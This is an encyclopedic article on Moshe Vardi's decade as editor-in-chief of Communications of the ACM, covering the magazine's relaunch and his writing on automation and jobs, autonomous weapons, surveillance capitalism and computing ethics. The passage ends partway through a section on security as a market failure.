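# Moshe Vardi at Communications of the ACM: his editorship and his writing on computing's responsibilities

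## How did Vardi remake Communications of the ACM?

Moshe Vardi is a logician and computer scientist who has taught at Rice University in Houston since 1993. Much of his research is on automated verification, which uses logic to check by machine whether hardware or software does what its designers specified. Rice University's *Moshe Vardi wins ACM Presidential Award* (2017) lists more than 500 technical articles by him and includes the 2000 Gödel Prize for theoretical computer science among his honours.

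The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is an international society of computing researchers and practitioners. In 2008 it had about 90,000 members, whose dues included its monthly magazine, Communications of the ACM (Communications). Each issue has an editor's letter near the front, a signed page of opinion usually written by the editor-in-chief. Vardi held that post until 2017 and wrote a letter about every two months. His letters had a large audience partly because he had first rebuilt the magazine they appeared in.

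### How the magazine lost its readers

In the 1970s, when Vardi was a graduate student, Communications published some of the founding papers of the field. E. F. Codd's 1970 article introduced the relational model, which arranges data in tables and still underlies most databases. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, the method of encryption and digital signature named after their initials. By the 1990s the magazine leaned heavily towards management information systems (MIS), the study of how organisations use computers, and many members had stopped reading it. In his farewell letter, *Ten Years at the Helm of Communications of the ACM*, Vardi wrote that it had become "MIS Monthly". The label exaggerates a little. For the January 2007 issue, dblp's *Communications of the ACM (CACM), Volume 50, 2007* lists articles on supply chains and global information systems,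 but also one on matching data across different sources.

Vardi blames no one in particular for the change. Editors at an ordinary scholarly journal choose among the papers they receive, and authors decide where to send papers largely by looking at what a journal has already printed. If a journal prints a few more MIS articles one year, it receives more MIS submissions the next, and other authors go elsewhere. Vardi called this process emergence and compared it to a neighbourhood that changes character over a couple of decades as households move in and out, with no one directing it.

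Peter Denning, who edited the magazine from 1983 to 1992, gives a different account. In the mid-1970s authors waited an average of three years to see their papers in print. In 1978 ACM planned a line of specialist research journals, the Transactions, each of which would pay its own way. Six had started by 1983, and Communications dropped the matching departments. Members who had complained that its research on databases or programming languages was three years old now got no research on those subjects in the magazine. In 1982 the ACM Council approved a redesign with news, columns, practical articles and conference papers rewritten for a general readership. But it could pay for only two new editors and one journalist, and Denning thought he needed five editors and three journalists. Good conference papers proved hard to get, and he eventually gave up the research section. In *Anyone ever heard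 of teaching a case study of Initial Unix?*, the computer scientist Douglas McIlroy (2024) recalled that he had edited for three ACM journals and chaired its Turing Award committee, but left the society when the reform took away his view of the whole field.

The two accounts mostly explain different decades. The new journals explain why research papers disappeared around 1980, but not why MIS in particular later filled the space. Emergence explains that drift, provided no editor pushes against it. An earlier essay by Vardi (2008), unlike his farewell letter, reports that in 1996 ACM's Publications Board decided that professional staff should largely run the magazine, and that the board did not replace the last editor-in-chief when his term ended. A staff of five then mostly printed what was submitted.

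Not everyone saw a decline. Al Aho and Georg Gottlob, two of Vardi's section editors, wrote in Communications in April 2014 that MIS scholars regarded it as the top outlet in their field. ACM's president defended the applied material in *Fifty Years and Still Growing*, also published in Communications, arguing that far more of the work in computing goes into designing and supporting applications than into new algorithms. But software practitioners, who might have liked such material, were unhappy too. Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who sat on the board of Queue, ACM's magazine for practitioners, reported in *Queue, CACM, and the rebirth of the ACM* that people inside the society thought Communications was out of touch with both academics and practitioners.

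### The relaunch

In 2005 David Patterson, then ACM's president, set up a task force on the magazine. Its members wanted to model it on Science, the American journal that combines news and commentary with research papers from every discipline. Vardi told a member of the Publications Board that year that this could not be done. Patterson still asked him to do it in early 2006, and he agreed after some hesitation.

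The task force's members were all ACM insiders, so Vardi sought more opinions before settling on a plan. In the winter and spring of 2007 he consulted the chairs of ACM's special interest groups, which run many of its conferences, and then held focus groups of about 25 people each in New York, San Francisco and London. The participants wanted a printed magazine with livelier opinion pages, and they wanted research back, in language that a non-specialist could follow. They also advised against competing with Queue, so Vardi printed Queue's articles as a section of Communications. The Publications Board approved his plan in May 2007 and the ACM Council approved it in June. The redesigned magazine appeared in July 2008.

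Denning read the plan and recognised his own from 1982, "right down to the models envisioned for each section". The one major difference he saw was that ACM had now agreed to pay for it. Vardi conceded the likeness, but thought earlier redesigns had focused on content and appearance and paid too little attention to the organisation needed to produce a monthly magazine. Science, for comparison, had a staff of 100. By either account, the relaunch was original more for its staffing and funding than for its list of sections.

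Sources date the start of his tenure differently because he worked on the magazine for well over a year before readers saw the result. In a letter in the March issue of Communications of the ACM (2009), he dated the start to the fall of 2006. In his farewell letter he gave January 2007, which accounts for the "ten years" in the title. ACM (2017), announcing his successor, counted from the relaunch in July 2008. The post had been empty, so no outgoing editor handed over to him and there is no obvious first day. He stepped down on 30 June 2017, and Andrew Chien of the University of Chicago took over the next day. Vardi stayed on the board as a senior editor.

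### Filtration and curation

Vardi called the ordinary way of editing, in which editors and reviewers select from what authors submit, "filtration." If his diagnosis was right, better selection could not have saved the magazine, because the submissions themselves had changed. He therefore moved most of the magazine to what he called "curation," in which editors decide which topics it needs and look for people to write about them. Curation takes many editors, so he planned a board of around 50. By the end of his tenure the board had about 100 volunteers, whom he divided into teams for the different sections.

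| Section | Purpose | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|
| News | Developments in computing, in more depth than the general press offers | Professional journalists, under an editorial team |
| Viewpoints | Columns, opinion pieces and paired debates | Regular columnists, invited authors, some unsolicited pieces |
| Practice | Emerging technical problems, for software professionals | Authors whom Queue's board commissioned |
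| Contributed Articles | Peer-reviewed articles of interest across computing | Submissions, some at an editor's invitation |
| Review Articles | New developments and open questions in an area, at a high level | Peer-reviewed articles, which the board also sought out |
| Research Highlights | Outstanding conference papers, rewritten for a wide readership | Nominations from board members and approved organisations |

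The Contributed Articles section, which received 202 submissions in 2016, used both methods. Most submissions were unsolicited, but a significant fraction came from authors whom an editor had encouraged to write on a particular topic. All went through the same peer review, and the invited ones did better, which Vardi attributed to the choice of topic and author. He gave no acceptance rates for either group, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

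The Research Highlights section was meant to bring back what the magazine had lost. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which is fast but scatters the field. Vardi thought nobody could keep track of computing the way a reader of Science could follow all of science. Board members or approved outside bodies, such as ACM's special interest groups, nominate papers that have already appeared at a conference. The board makes the final choice and asks the authors to rewrite the paper and widen its scope. An expert then adds a one-page introduction, called a Technical Perspective, explaining why the problem matters and what the main ideas are. In March 2009, for example, Daniel Spielman introduced a paper by Venkatesan Guruswami and Atri Rudra on correcting errors in transmitted data up to the theoretical limit. Denning had tried to draw on the same conferences in the 1980s and failed.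 Vardi's board succeeded, though slowly at first. By March 2009, only about ten special interest groups had applied to nominate papers, in a field with hundreds of conferences.

Curation meant declining articles that still suited the old magazine, which made up a significant fraction of those that arrived in the first months. This presumably hurt the MIS scholars most. Curation also depended on finding willing authors. The focus groups had asked for controversy, so Vardi created Point-Counterpoint, a feature that paired opposing articles on subjects such as electronic voting and net neutrality. Vardi admitted in *More Debate, Please!* that eighteen months after the relaunch he had no more pairs in hand, and that several people had turned down his invitations because they did not want a head-on confrontation.

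### What readers made of it

In April 2009 ACM sent a survey to 5,000 readers and received 608 completed replies. Scott Delman, the magazine's publisher, reported the results in the July issue of Communications of the ACM (2009). Of respondents, 94.8% were satisfied or very satisfied with the magazine's editorial focus and format, up from 37.9% in the previous survey several years earlier. The editor's letter was the most-read department, at 85.2%.

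Delman called a double-digit response rate exceptional and usually a strong sign of definitive results. The rate may be good for a magazine, but 88% of the people asked did not reply, and those who like a publication may well be more willing to fill in its questionnaire. Strictly, the survey shows that about 576 readers out of 5,000 were satisfied. Members who had already left ACM in disgust had little chance of being surveyed. The 57-point rise in satisfaction is harder to dismiss than the level, because it is far too big to be chance, and if enthusiasts were over-represented in both surveys, some of the bias cancels out. However, Delman gave neither the size nor the response rate of the earlier survey. It is also puzzling that only 68.6% of respondents had noticed the revamp, which means that at least a quarter of respondents were satisfied with the magazine without having noticed the change.

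The survey gives some evidence about Vardi's audience. About 41% of respondents were software developers or engineers and only 20% were academics, so Vardi, a professor, was writing to more practitioners than academics. When ACM asked respondents for their favourites, research papers came first, with 53.1%, and the editor's letter was not among the leading choices that Delman reported. ACM cited a circulation of nearly 100,000 in 2017, but this is weaker evidence about his audience because the magazine comes with membership.

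Outside opinion was less favorable than the survey. The theorist Lance Fortnow, in *nsf and cacm* (2008), judged the first new issue "definitely an improvement" but found no article that truly excited him, and thought the magazine would have to take more risks. Vardi replied in the comments by asking him to submit something. Cantrill, a practitioner, called the relaunch a success, though he was on Queue's board and so hardly neutral. Vardi's slides for a 2010 talk at Informatics Europe include complaints from two readers. One had glanced at every article and not found "one good one", and the other thought the magazine sometimes read like publicity for big companies. In 2024, seven years after Vardi had left, McIlroy was happy to find one important technical article in each issue and a couple of interesting columnists, but thought the rest generally "insipid".

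### What he wrote about

Many of Vardi's early letters were about how computer scientists publish. In May 2009 he asked why computing, alone among the sciences as far as he knew, published mainly through conferences rather than journals. Fortnow replied in the magazine that August with a column telling the field to grow up and publish as other fields did. Others objected that computing journals took a year or more to reach a decision. In *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*, Vardi agreed that the journals were slow, though he admitted he had only anecdotes as evidence, and blamed his readers, who were the journals' editors and referees. By early 2011 the magazine had run 16 pieces on the subject, according to a list by Jonathan Grudin that UMBC (2011) shared.

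His evidence was sometimes weak. He argued in one article that conference reviewing had got worse because reviewers no longer met face to face. A blog post, *technology has social consequences* (2011), objected that he had offered one anecdote and some vague impressions. His July 2010 letter on needlessly harsh reviewing, "Hypercriticality", had better support. The Computing Community Consortium (2011) published US National Science Foundation figures showing that computing reviewers rated proposals 0.41 points lower than reviewers in other fields did, on a scale of 1 to 5. That fits his complaint, although weaker proposals would produce the same gap.

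The letters also got him into disputes. In January 2010 he described a famous 1979 article against formal verification, his own research area, as "rather misguided". Two of its authors, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, protested in Communications of the ACM's *Too Much Debate?* that an editor-in-chief should not use his position to attack people who had no chance to reply. Vardi apologised for any slight, but answered that he had taken no "vow of silence" and that anyone who disagreed could write in. He continued to use the page for his own opinions. In the same years he discussed why ACM did not make its publications free to read (Communications has since become fully open access), the financial crisis of 2008, the offshoring of software jobs and computing's poor image among students. His letters on AI and employment came later.

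## What did he write as editor about automation, AI and work?

Vardi first wrote about job losses in connection with offshoring, not automation. In 2003 and 2004, American companies were moving software work to India, consulting firms predicted that millions of jobs would follow, and many students concluded that computing had no future. The ACM Council responded in 2004 by setting up a task force, which Vardi co-chaired with Frank Mayadas. Its 2006 report, *Globalization and Offshoring of Software*, by Aspray, Mayadas and Vardi, took an international rather than an American view. The task force found no real reason to believe that information technology jobs were leaving the developed countries.

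Vardi returned to the report in May 2010, in his letter *Globalization and Offshoring of Software Revisited*, and thought its conclusions were still sound. American IT employment and wages had recovered from the dot-com crash by 2005, and he saw no evidence that offshoring had measurably reduced total IT employment in rich countries. Many people had lost their jobs, and call centres had moved more than most other work, but offshoring had also lifted tens of millions of Indians out of poverty. When people asked him for a "one-bit answer" on whether offshoring was good or bad, he replied that it depended on whom they meant.

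The recovery is weaker evidence than he suggested, because IT employment might have grown even faster without offshoring. In 2010 he argued, as most economists do about trade, that some people lose out but total employment recovers, and that education helps the losers compete. He was later less confident about automation.

### From intelligent machines to lost jobs

Vardi's letter "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future" opened the January 2012 issue, which also carried a piece on the death of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI (dblp, *Communications of the ACM, Volume 55*). In March, a reader replied in *From Syntax to Semantics for AI* (2012) that AI would not replace human reasoning in the near future, because programs only follow rules and somebody still has to define the problems.

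In October 2012 Vardi took the subject to a general audience with *The consequences of machine intelligence*, an article in *The Atlantic*. He asked what people would do if machines could do almost any of their work, a question he repeated for years. He conceded that the people who thought most about machines surpassing humans were "not quite in the mainstream". Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, who was in the mainstream, had published a similar warning in 2000, but Vardi thought it had made little impact.

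In July 2013 Communications printed an article on AI and unemployment by Martin Ford, with an introductory letter by Vardi called "The Great Robotics Debate". In *Could Robots and Automation cause an Unemployment Crisis*, Ford (2013) summarised his argument that most work, including much skilled work, is at some level routine and predictable, so extra training may not protect anyone. Vardi's letter dealt with whether automation destroys more jobs than it creates. Optimists held that technology has always both destroyed and created jobs, while pessimists answered that information technology was destroying them at an unprecedented speed.

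Vardi moved closer to the pessimists in February 2015, in *Is Information Technology Destroying the Middle Class?* He was answering David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who had told a meeting of central bankers the previous summer that journalists and experts overstated how far machines replace people. Autor argued that people know more than they can put into words, which he called Polanyi's Paradox after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and that programmers therefore cannot write rules for much of what people do. Vardi accepted that this made major displacement of labour unlikely for about ten years. But Autor had also noted that computer scientists were trying to overcome this barrier with machines that learn from examples, and Vardi thought it risky to bet that they would not succeed within fifty years.

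He put more weight on another of Autor's findings, the polarisation of the labour market. Computers take over routine office and factory work, which is mostly in the middle of the pay scale. They do not easily take over cleaning or care, which need movement and human contact, and they make many professionals more productive. The number of middle-paid jobs had shrunk in the United States over twenty years, and in 16 European Union countries too. This is good evidence for growing inequality but weaker evidence for technological unemployment (a loss of work to machines without enough new work to replace it), because the number of jobs at both ends of the pay scale was growing.

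### Weapons and driverless cars

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 20,000 people signed it, including nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers. Communications followed in December with a Point-Counterpoint, the paired-debate feature for which Vardi had once struggled to find authors. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch argued for a ban on the grounds that letting machines make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued that well-designed autonomous weapons could spare civilians.

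In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Vardi doubted both Goose's and Arkin's arguments. Against Goose, he argued that killing in modern war already results from many decisions, some human and some mechanical, and that nobody can say exactly where the line between them runs. He allowed that Arkin might be right technically, but expected weapons designers to keep working mainly on making weapons more lethal. He also thought the word "autonomous" too vague to support a ban. In the film *The Terminator*, he pointed out, the killer robot's victim is chosen by Skynet, a network of computers, so the robot itself is not autonomous.

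The Skynet example does little to weaken the open letter, which defined the weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. No human intervenes in Skynet's choice either, so the ban would still cover the system as a whole. A treaty can also be useful when the limits of what it covers are unclear, and Vardi himself listed the bans on chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers as successes. One reader wrote that the ACM Code of Ethics already answered Vardi's difficulty. Vardi took no side in the end, but he welcomed the debate as the first time, to his knowledge, that computing researchers had publicly faced such a serious issue. He overlooked the public debate among computer scientists in the 1980s, some of it in Communications itself, about whether anyone could trust the software for America's planned missile defences.

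He was much more definite about cars. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In his May letter, *The moral imperative of artificial intelligence*, Vardi (2016) took the victory as proof that machine learning offers a way around Polanyi's Paradox. His next example was driving. Economists had written in 2004 that it was unlikely to be automated soon, but a year later a Stanford vehicle drove itself more than 100 miles across a desert. Vardi expected engineers to solve the remaining technical problems within the coming decade.

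Vardi weighed the lives that automated driving could save against the jobs it would eliminate. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year worldwide, and human error causes over 90% of them, so automated driving could save more than a million lives a year. In the United States, close to 10% of jobs involve operating a vehicle, and most of those would disappear. Vardi held that saving lives must take precedence, so computing professionals have a moral duty to develop the technology. He held that they also have a duty to acknowledge the harm the technology does and to work with social scientists on remedies, which he expected to be political rather than technical.

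The figure of a million lives is an upper limit, because it assumes that automated cars replace nearly all human drivers, including in poor countries, and cause almost no fatal crashes. Vardi also suggested that jobs lost to automation might explain the rise in deaths among middle-aged white Americans that the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton had just reported. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because other rich countries were also automating their factories, and Case and Deaton found no such rise there.

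Vardi returned to offshoring in *Globalization, Computing, and Their Political Impact*, published in November 2016, the month of the American presidential election. He still thought the task force had been right about IT jobs, but regretted that it had looked only at IT. Foreign competition had forced American manufacturers to replace workers with machines. Their productivity roughly doubled between 1995 and 2015, so output was near a record while employment fell steeply. He connected the resulting grievances with the vote for Brexit and the rise of Donald Trump, and told computing professionals, who had benefited from these changes, that their responsibility went beyond their technical work.

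### The case on jobs and the 2016 forecast

Vardi made his fullest case outside the magazine, in talks and articles of 2015 and 2016. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Within a few decades machines will be able to do most of the work that people now do.
2. Employment recovered after earlier waves of automation, but this does not guarantee that it will recover again.
3. An economy needs a long time to adjust to a change of this size.
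4. Society should therefore start preparing before the change arrives.

His wording of the first premise varied. In *The Future of Work*, a 2015 essay, Vardi expected machines to do "much of the work that humans can do" by 2045. By February 2016, according to Rice University's *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), he expected them to manage almost any job within 30 years. He used an analogy for the second premise in *Are robots going to steal your job?*, a Guardian article of April 2016. Someone heating water sees it get hotter, he wrote, and may conclude that heating only ever produces hotter water, until it boils. On the third, he estimated that societies took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the industrial revolution.

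Vardi made his much-reported forecast on 14 February 2016, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Washington. News reports made it sound simpler than it was. *Scientists Warn that Robots and Artificial Intelligence Could Eliminate Work* (Zillman, 2016) reported in Fortune that automation could cause mass unemployment in industries from transport to sex work. In its announcement, Rice asked whether the global economy could adapt to "greater than 50 percent unemployment". According to GeekWire, Vardi said at the meeting that half the world's population may not have a job within 30 years, or by about 2046.

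In this last version, Vardi was referring to labour force participation, the share of people of working age and above who have a job or are looking for one. He did not mean the share of all human beings with jobs, which was already below half in 2016 because children and retired people are so numerous. GeekWire gave the American participation rate as 62.4%, so a fall to half would be a drop of about 12 percentage points over 30 years. That is serious, but very different from a rise in the official unemployment rate from 5% to 50%. Participation also falls for reasons unconnected with machines, such as an ageing population or more years in education.

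Vardi did not want a life of only leisure, even if an economy could support everyone, because he believed that work is essential to human well-being. He supported this belief with two stories, the expulsion from Eden, after which people had to work but also became inventive, and a 1904 play by Theodor Herzl in which a method of making flour without growing wheat ruins a society. The stories illustrate his worry but do not show that it is correct. Many people without paid work stay busy with things they value, and much of the misery of unemployment comes from poverty and lost status, which a society without work might not have.

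### The economists' reply

Most economists accept that machines destroy jobs, but argue that automation also makes goods cheaper and people richer, so people buy more, and the extra demand creates work, some of it in tasks that did not exist before. Nobody in 1900 could have foreseen that health care, finance and entertainment would employ far more Americans than farming. In *Humans, machines, and the future of work*, Vardi (2016) quoted the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who said that earlier economists had predicted displaced people would find other jobs, perhaps after a long adjustment, and that "by and large, that prediction has proven to be true."

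Vardi answered that earlier machines replaced people in some tasks and left them others, while AI researchers are trying to build machines that outcompete people in almost everything. If they succeed, new demand would create work for machines. He imagined two horses talking at the beginning of the 20th century, one worried about cars and the other expecting new kinds of work for horses. Horse employment peaked in 1915. The comparison depends on people running out of things they can do better or more cheaply than a machine, which the economists dispute. People also differ from horses in that they can vote, own shares and decide what to buy.

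He cited US data showing that output, productivity, employment and incomes rose together from the 1950s to about 1980. After that, productivity and output kept climbing while private employment and median household income flattened, which he called the great decoupling. He also cited a finding that in 2010 only 0.5% of American workers were in industries that had not existed in 2000. The decoupling has several possible causes besides machines, including trade and weaker unions. The 0.5% figure leaves out new jobs in old industries, such as programming jobs at a bank.

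At a conference in June 2016, Communications of the ACM reported, Vardi said that nobody would automate the job of clearing restaurant tables, because it takes dexterity and awareness and pays only the minimum wage. If he was right, low wages keep some people employed even when a machine could in principle do the work, which counts against mass unemployment. He had good evidence that many people would be paid less, but predicting mass unemployment also requires assuming that machines will become cheaper than the cheapest worker. His case for preparing can hold without that assumption, since a real chance of mass unemployment is reason enough to prepare.

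### What has happened since

In February 2015 Vardi thought a major displacement of labour unlikely for ten years, and he was right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment between 4% and 5% throughout 2025, and participation at a little over 62%, almost exactly the figure GeekWire gave in 2016. If participation were falling evenly towards 50% by 2046, it would have lost nearly four points by 2025. Vardi never said that the fall would be even, so good employment figures could hardly count against his longer forecast before the 2040s, which makes it difficult to test.

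He did less well on driving. He had allowed a decade, ending in May 2026, for solving the technical problems. By 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was selling rides with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, so engineers had solved the problems in some places but not everywhere. In June 2016 he predicted the loss of 10 million American driving jobs, but actual losses were nowhere near that number. He also predicted that within 25 to 30 years it would be illegal for people to drive on ordinary streets, a period that ends in the 2040s.

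In an interview on 4 October 2026, Vardi told Avi Blizovsky (2026), of the Israeli science website Hayadan, that he had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their work and mathematicians among the last. Instead, driverless cars had spread more slowly than he expected, while young researchers in mathematical fields were already asking what place they would have when AI systems help with their research.

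A machine that helps prove a theorem has not necessarily taken a mathematician's job, just as AlphaGo did not put Go players out of work. Still, the order of events is surprising given his 2015 account, in which computers could not match high-level cognitive skills. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof and a failed attempt does little harm, while a car that makes a mistake can kill someone. Like proof, Go has exact rules and a clear result, so AlphaGo was poor evidence about driving, which was Polanyi's own example of a skill that nobody can learn from theory.

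In the same interview, Vardi was more cautious about forecasts than he had been in 2016 and would not describe life ten years ahead in detail. He said human beings were the complicated part. He worried that AI companies were spending huge sums without a business model to justify it, and that the bubble might burst and do serious economic damage, though he added that he was no expert on business and relied partly on the financial press. He did not think this would stop the technology, since the internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash, and he expects AI to have a much larger effect than the internet did. When doctoral students ask him what to do, he advises them to be flexible and agile.

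## Why does he say computing is not value-neutral?

Vardi's worry about jobs was part of a wider claim that the people who build a technology share responsibility for what it does to society. Philosophers call the opposing view the value-neutrality thesis. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller illustrates it with a knife, which one person may use to murder someone and another to peel an apple for a starving person. If the thesis is right, the knife itself is neither good nor bad, and only its users are responsible for the results. Miller adds that philosophers of technology now widely reject the thesis.

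"Not value-neutral" is a summary of Vardi's position, not his own phrase. In 2009 he wrote that "technology has societal consequences", which is a weaker claim, since someone who thinks technology is neutral can still agree that it has consequences. He came closer to denying neutrality in 2020, when he wrote about efficiency.

### From the financial crisis to the free internet

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and central banks had to rescue the world's financial system. A year later, in his editor's letter *The Financial Meltdown and Computing*, Vardi told computing professionals to stop seeing themselves as hapless victims of the crisis. Computers had made possible a financial system so complex that even specialists could not judge its risks. He mentioned the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on automated computer trading, and the Asian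 crisis ten years later, and claimed that financial crises had never been so frequent. He concluded that computing professionals shared responsibility for the meltdown.

The claim about frequency is wrong. The United States alone had banking panics in 1873, 1884, 1890 and 1893, long before computers. *Can IT Lean Against the Wind?*, a reply in the magazine, explained computing's part more precisely. Banks could trade in milliseconds but needed hours of overnight processing to work out what they would lose if a trading partner failed. When Lehman collapsed, they had no routine for stopping payments already on their way to it, so their IT staff disconnected the systems and money stopped moving. On this account, IT did not cause the crisis, but the gap between fast trading and slow risk assessment played a major role. This supports Vardi's "us" better than his own argument about complexity does,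 because computing people built the fast trading systems and neglected the risk assessment.

Vardi returned to the theme in his column Vardi's Insights after he gave up the editorship. In January 2018 he compared himself to the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who wins what he takes for simulated battles and then learns that he has destroyed a real planet. Vardi had taken up programming at 16 because it was fun, and he now saw that it had social harms, namely the effect of automation on working-class people, fake news, and a rise in teenage depression. He also praised Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of the 1980s dispute over missile-defence software and that he had overlooked when he wrote about autonomous weapons in 2015. He reused most of this column in a 2023 talk, *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*.

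In the March 2018 issue of Communications of the ACM, Vardi answered John Perry Barlow, a digital-rights campaigner who in 1996 had told governments to leave cyberspace alone. Vardi thought this naive because what happens online affects the physical world. Newspapers were struggling because their advertising had moved to Google and Facebook, and a cyberattack might one day knock out a power grid. His main example was bitcoin, which he called a bubble and a growing risk to the financial system. His warning about the financial system has not come true so far, since cryptocurrency prices fell steeply in 2018 and again in 2022 without setting off anything like the 2008 crisis.

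Vardi published "How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet" in Communications of the ACM that July. He argued that companies could not charge for search or social media because activists with roots in the 1960s counterculture had insisted that information should be free. The companies sold advertising instead and needed personal data to target it well, so the internet became "a huge surveillance machine". In his view, users still pay because advertisers add the cost to the price of their goods. The social scientist Shoshana Zuboff calls this business model surveillance capitalism, in which a company earns money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict or influence what they do.

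Several readers objected in the September issue of Communications of the ACM. Henry Lieberman and Christopher Fry blamed "the suits" rather than the hippies, since the early internet had offered free information without surveillance. George Rappolt argued that a service like Facebook is worth little to anyone until their friends have joined, so it has to be free at first, whatever its founders believe. John Markoff, a journalist who had covered Silicon Valley for four decades, pointed out that radio and television had relied on advertising long before Google. Vardi replied that the suits were responsible too, but that this did not excuse the people who kept demanding free information. He said advertising had won only because there was no other way to make money from something free.

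Markoff gives the strongest counterexample to Vardi's history. Broadcasters gave programmes away for decades without tracking individual viewers, so free content alone does not lead to surveillance. Surveillance also required cheap data collection and weak privacy laws.

### Efficiency as a built-in value

Vardi's best argument against neutrality is about what computer scientists choose to optimise. He made it in *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (2020), written as the spread of Covid-19 was revealing how little shops and factories had in reserve. An efficient system is well adapted to present conditions, while a resilient one can cope when conditions change. Computer science students learn to analyse an algorithm by the time and memory it uses, but they learn much less about what happens when someone attacks it.

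His example was PageRank, Google's original method for ordering search results, which ranked a page by the number and quality of the links to it. People could manipulate it, and an industry grew up to push clients' pages up the results. He also used an example from biology. Simulated annealing, which improves a solution through many small random changes, usually finds better answers than algorithms that imitate sexual reproduction, yet most animals reproduce sexually. Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou had suggested that sex favours genes that work well in many combinations, which helps a species survive when its environment changes.

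Engineers who value efficiency also try to remove friction, the effort and delay of communicating. Mark Zuckerberg made "frictionless sharing" a goal at Facebook, and Vardi thought it led to fake news and extreme content, among other things. Two years into the pandemic, Vardi wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had "grossly underestimated" how much resilience had suffered.

This is a real reply to the knife example, because the designer's choice takes effect before any user decides. The philosopher John Danaher, writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), discusses a similar argument by David Morrow, who holds that a technology may not be neutral because it makes some options easier or harder for people to choose. Sending a rumour to a thousand strangers used to take money and work, and now takes a second. Each sender still makes a choice, but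 the designers have changed how many people will make it. The argument does not show that less friction is worse overall. Vardi pointed out that the same tools let people work and meet from home during the pandemic.

### Why he doubted that there was an ethics crisis

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook accounts to build psychological profiles of voters. In *Computer science faces an ethics crisis*, Zunger (2018) treated the scandal as proof of such a crisis, and universities hurried to set up ethics courses. Vardi was "deeply skeptical". In his January 2019 column, *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, he agreed that something was badly wrong but thought that Zunger and others had misdiagnosed it.

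Vardi compared computing with cars, whose crash fatality rate has been falling for a century. He attributed the fall to safer cars and roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws, not to ethics training for drivers. He argued that surveillance capitalism was very profitable and, in many countries, completely legal. It was unreasonable to expect companies to give up such a business because of moral qualms, so criticising it as "unethical" was misguided. He thought a society that dislikes the business should pass laws against it. Ethics still had a place, since people ban the sale of human organs because they find it repugnant, but the law enforces the ban. He answered the industry's complaint that regulation chills innovation by saying that regulation is meant to chill some kinds of innovation.

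Andrew Chien, Vardi's successor as editor, had already reached much the same view in his comment on the hippies dispute. Chien wrote that Google had looked for another business model for nearly four years and found nothing to match advertising, and that perhaps only government regulation was more powerful.

The car analogy is flawed because drivers correspond to Facebook's users, while the proposed ethics courses were for future engineers, who correspond to car designers. Designers' willingness to report a dangerous fault matters a good deal for road safety. Vardi also noted that the IT industry had lobbied successfully against regulation for decades, but he did not explain how the laws he wanted would pass despite that lobbying.

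### What he withdrew and what he kept

Vardi changed his mind in stages. In May 2021 he was still arguing that ethics was too narrow a lens for technology's effects on society, according to *Technology Is Driving the Future, But Who Is Steering?* (Vitt, 2021), the announcement of a lecture he gave in Vienna. Ten months later, in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, he called surveillance capitalism legal, enormously profitable and unethical. He judged it by the opening of the ACM Code of Ethics, which asks members to support the public good consistently, and thought it would be extremely difficult to argue that surveillance capitalism does so.

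He also described how Google had treated its ethics researchers. In 2020 managers asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or to take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru left in the dispute that followed, and Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading member of the team. In the column, Vardi reversed his 2019 opinion that it was misguided to call the business model unethical, without acknowledging the change.

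By January 2024 he was much angrier. In *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!* he cited Amnesty International's accusation that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, because its algorithms spread hatred of them. He told all computing professionals to accept responsibility for the state of computing.

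A year later, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, Vardi explicitly withdrew his denial that computing has an ethics crisis, but he kept his view that laws and regulation are needed. He changed his mind because his anxiety about the harms had grown and because employees of the largest technology companies did not, by and large, seem to be asking themselves hard questions. He presented the second reason as a belief and cited no survey or interviews to support it.

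Vardi asks these employees to consider whether their company supports the public good and what they should do if it does not, but he does not ask them to resign. To the question of whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, he answered, "It depends." He thought most people would agree that it is unethical to work for a tobacco company. He also asked whether it had been ethical for employees to stay at Uber under its former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, if they knew the firm was skirting regulations and disregarding safety problems. He acknowledged that people have to balance their own interests against other people's, but gave no test for deciding when to leave.

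The Code's opening gives little help with such a decision. When ACM was revising the Code in 2018, a reader, Alexander Simonelis, objected that computing professionals are not elected leaders and have no business ensuring "the public good". Catherine Flick and Keith Miller, defending the revision, replied that professionals can apply ideas such as harm and safety in their technical decisions. The finished Code also contains more specific duties. Members should report signs of risk that might result in harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. Vardi could have based firmer advice on that passage than on the opening.

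### Market failure

Vardi explains most of these harms as market failures, in which free exchange harms society because those who cause the harm do not pay for it. His fullest example is computer security, the subject of his November 2022 column in Communications of the ACM. Cryptographers had won three Turing Awards, yet after 75 years of computing nobody seemed to know how to build secure systems. In May 2021, a ransomware attack forced the operator of the US Colonial oil pipeline to shut it down.

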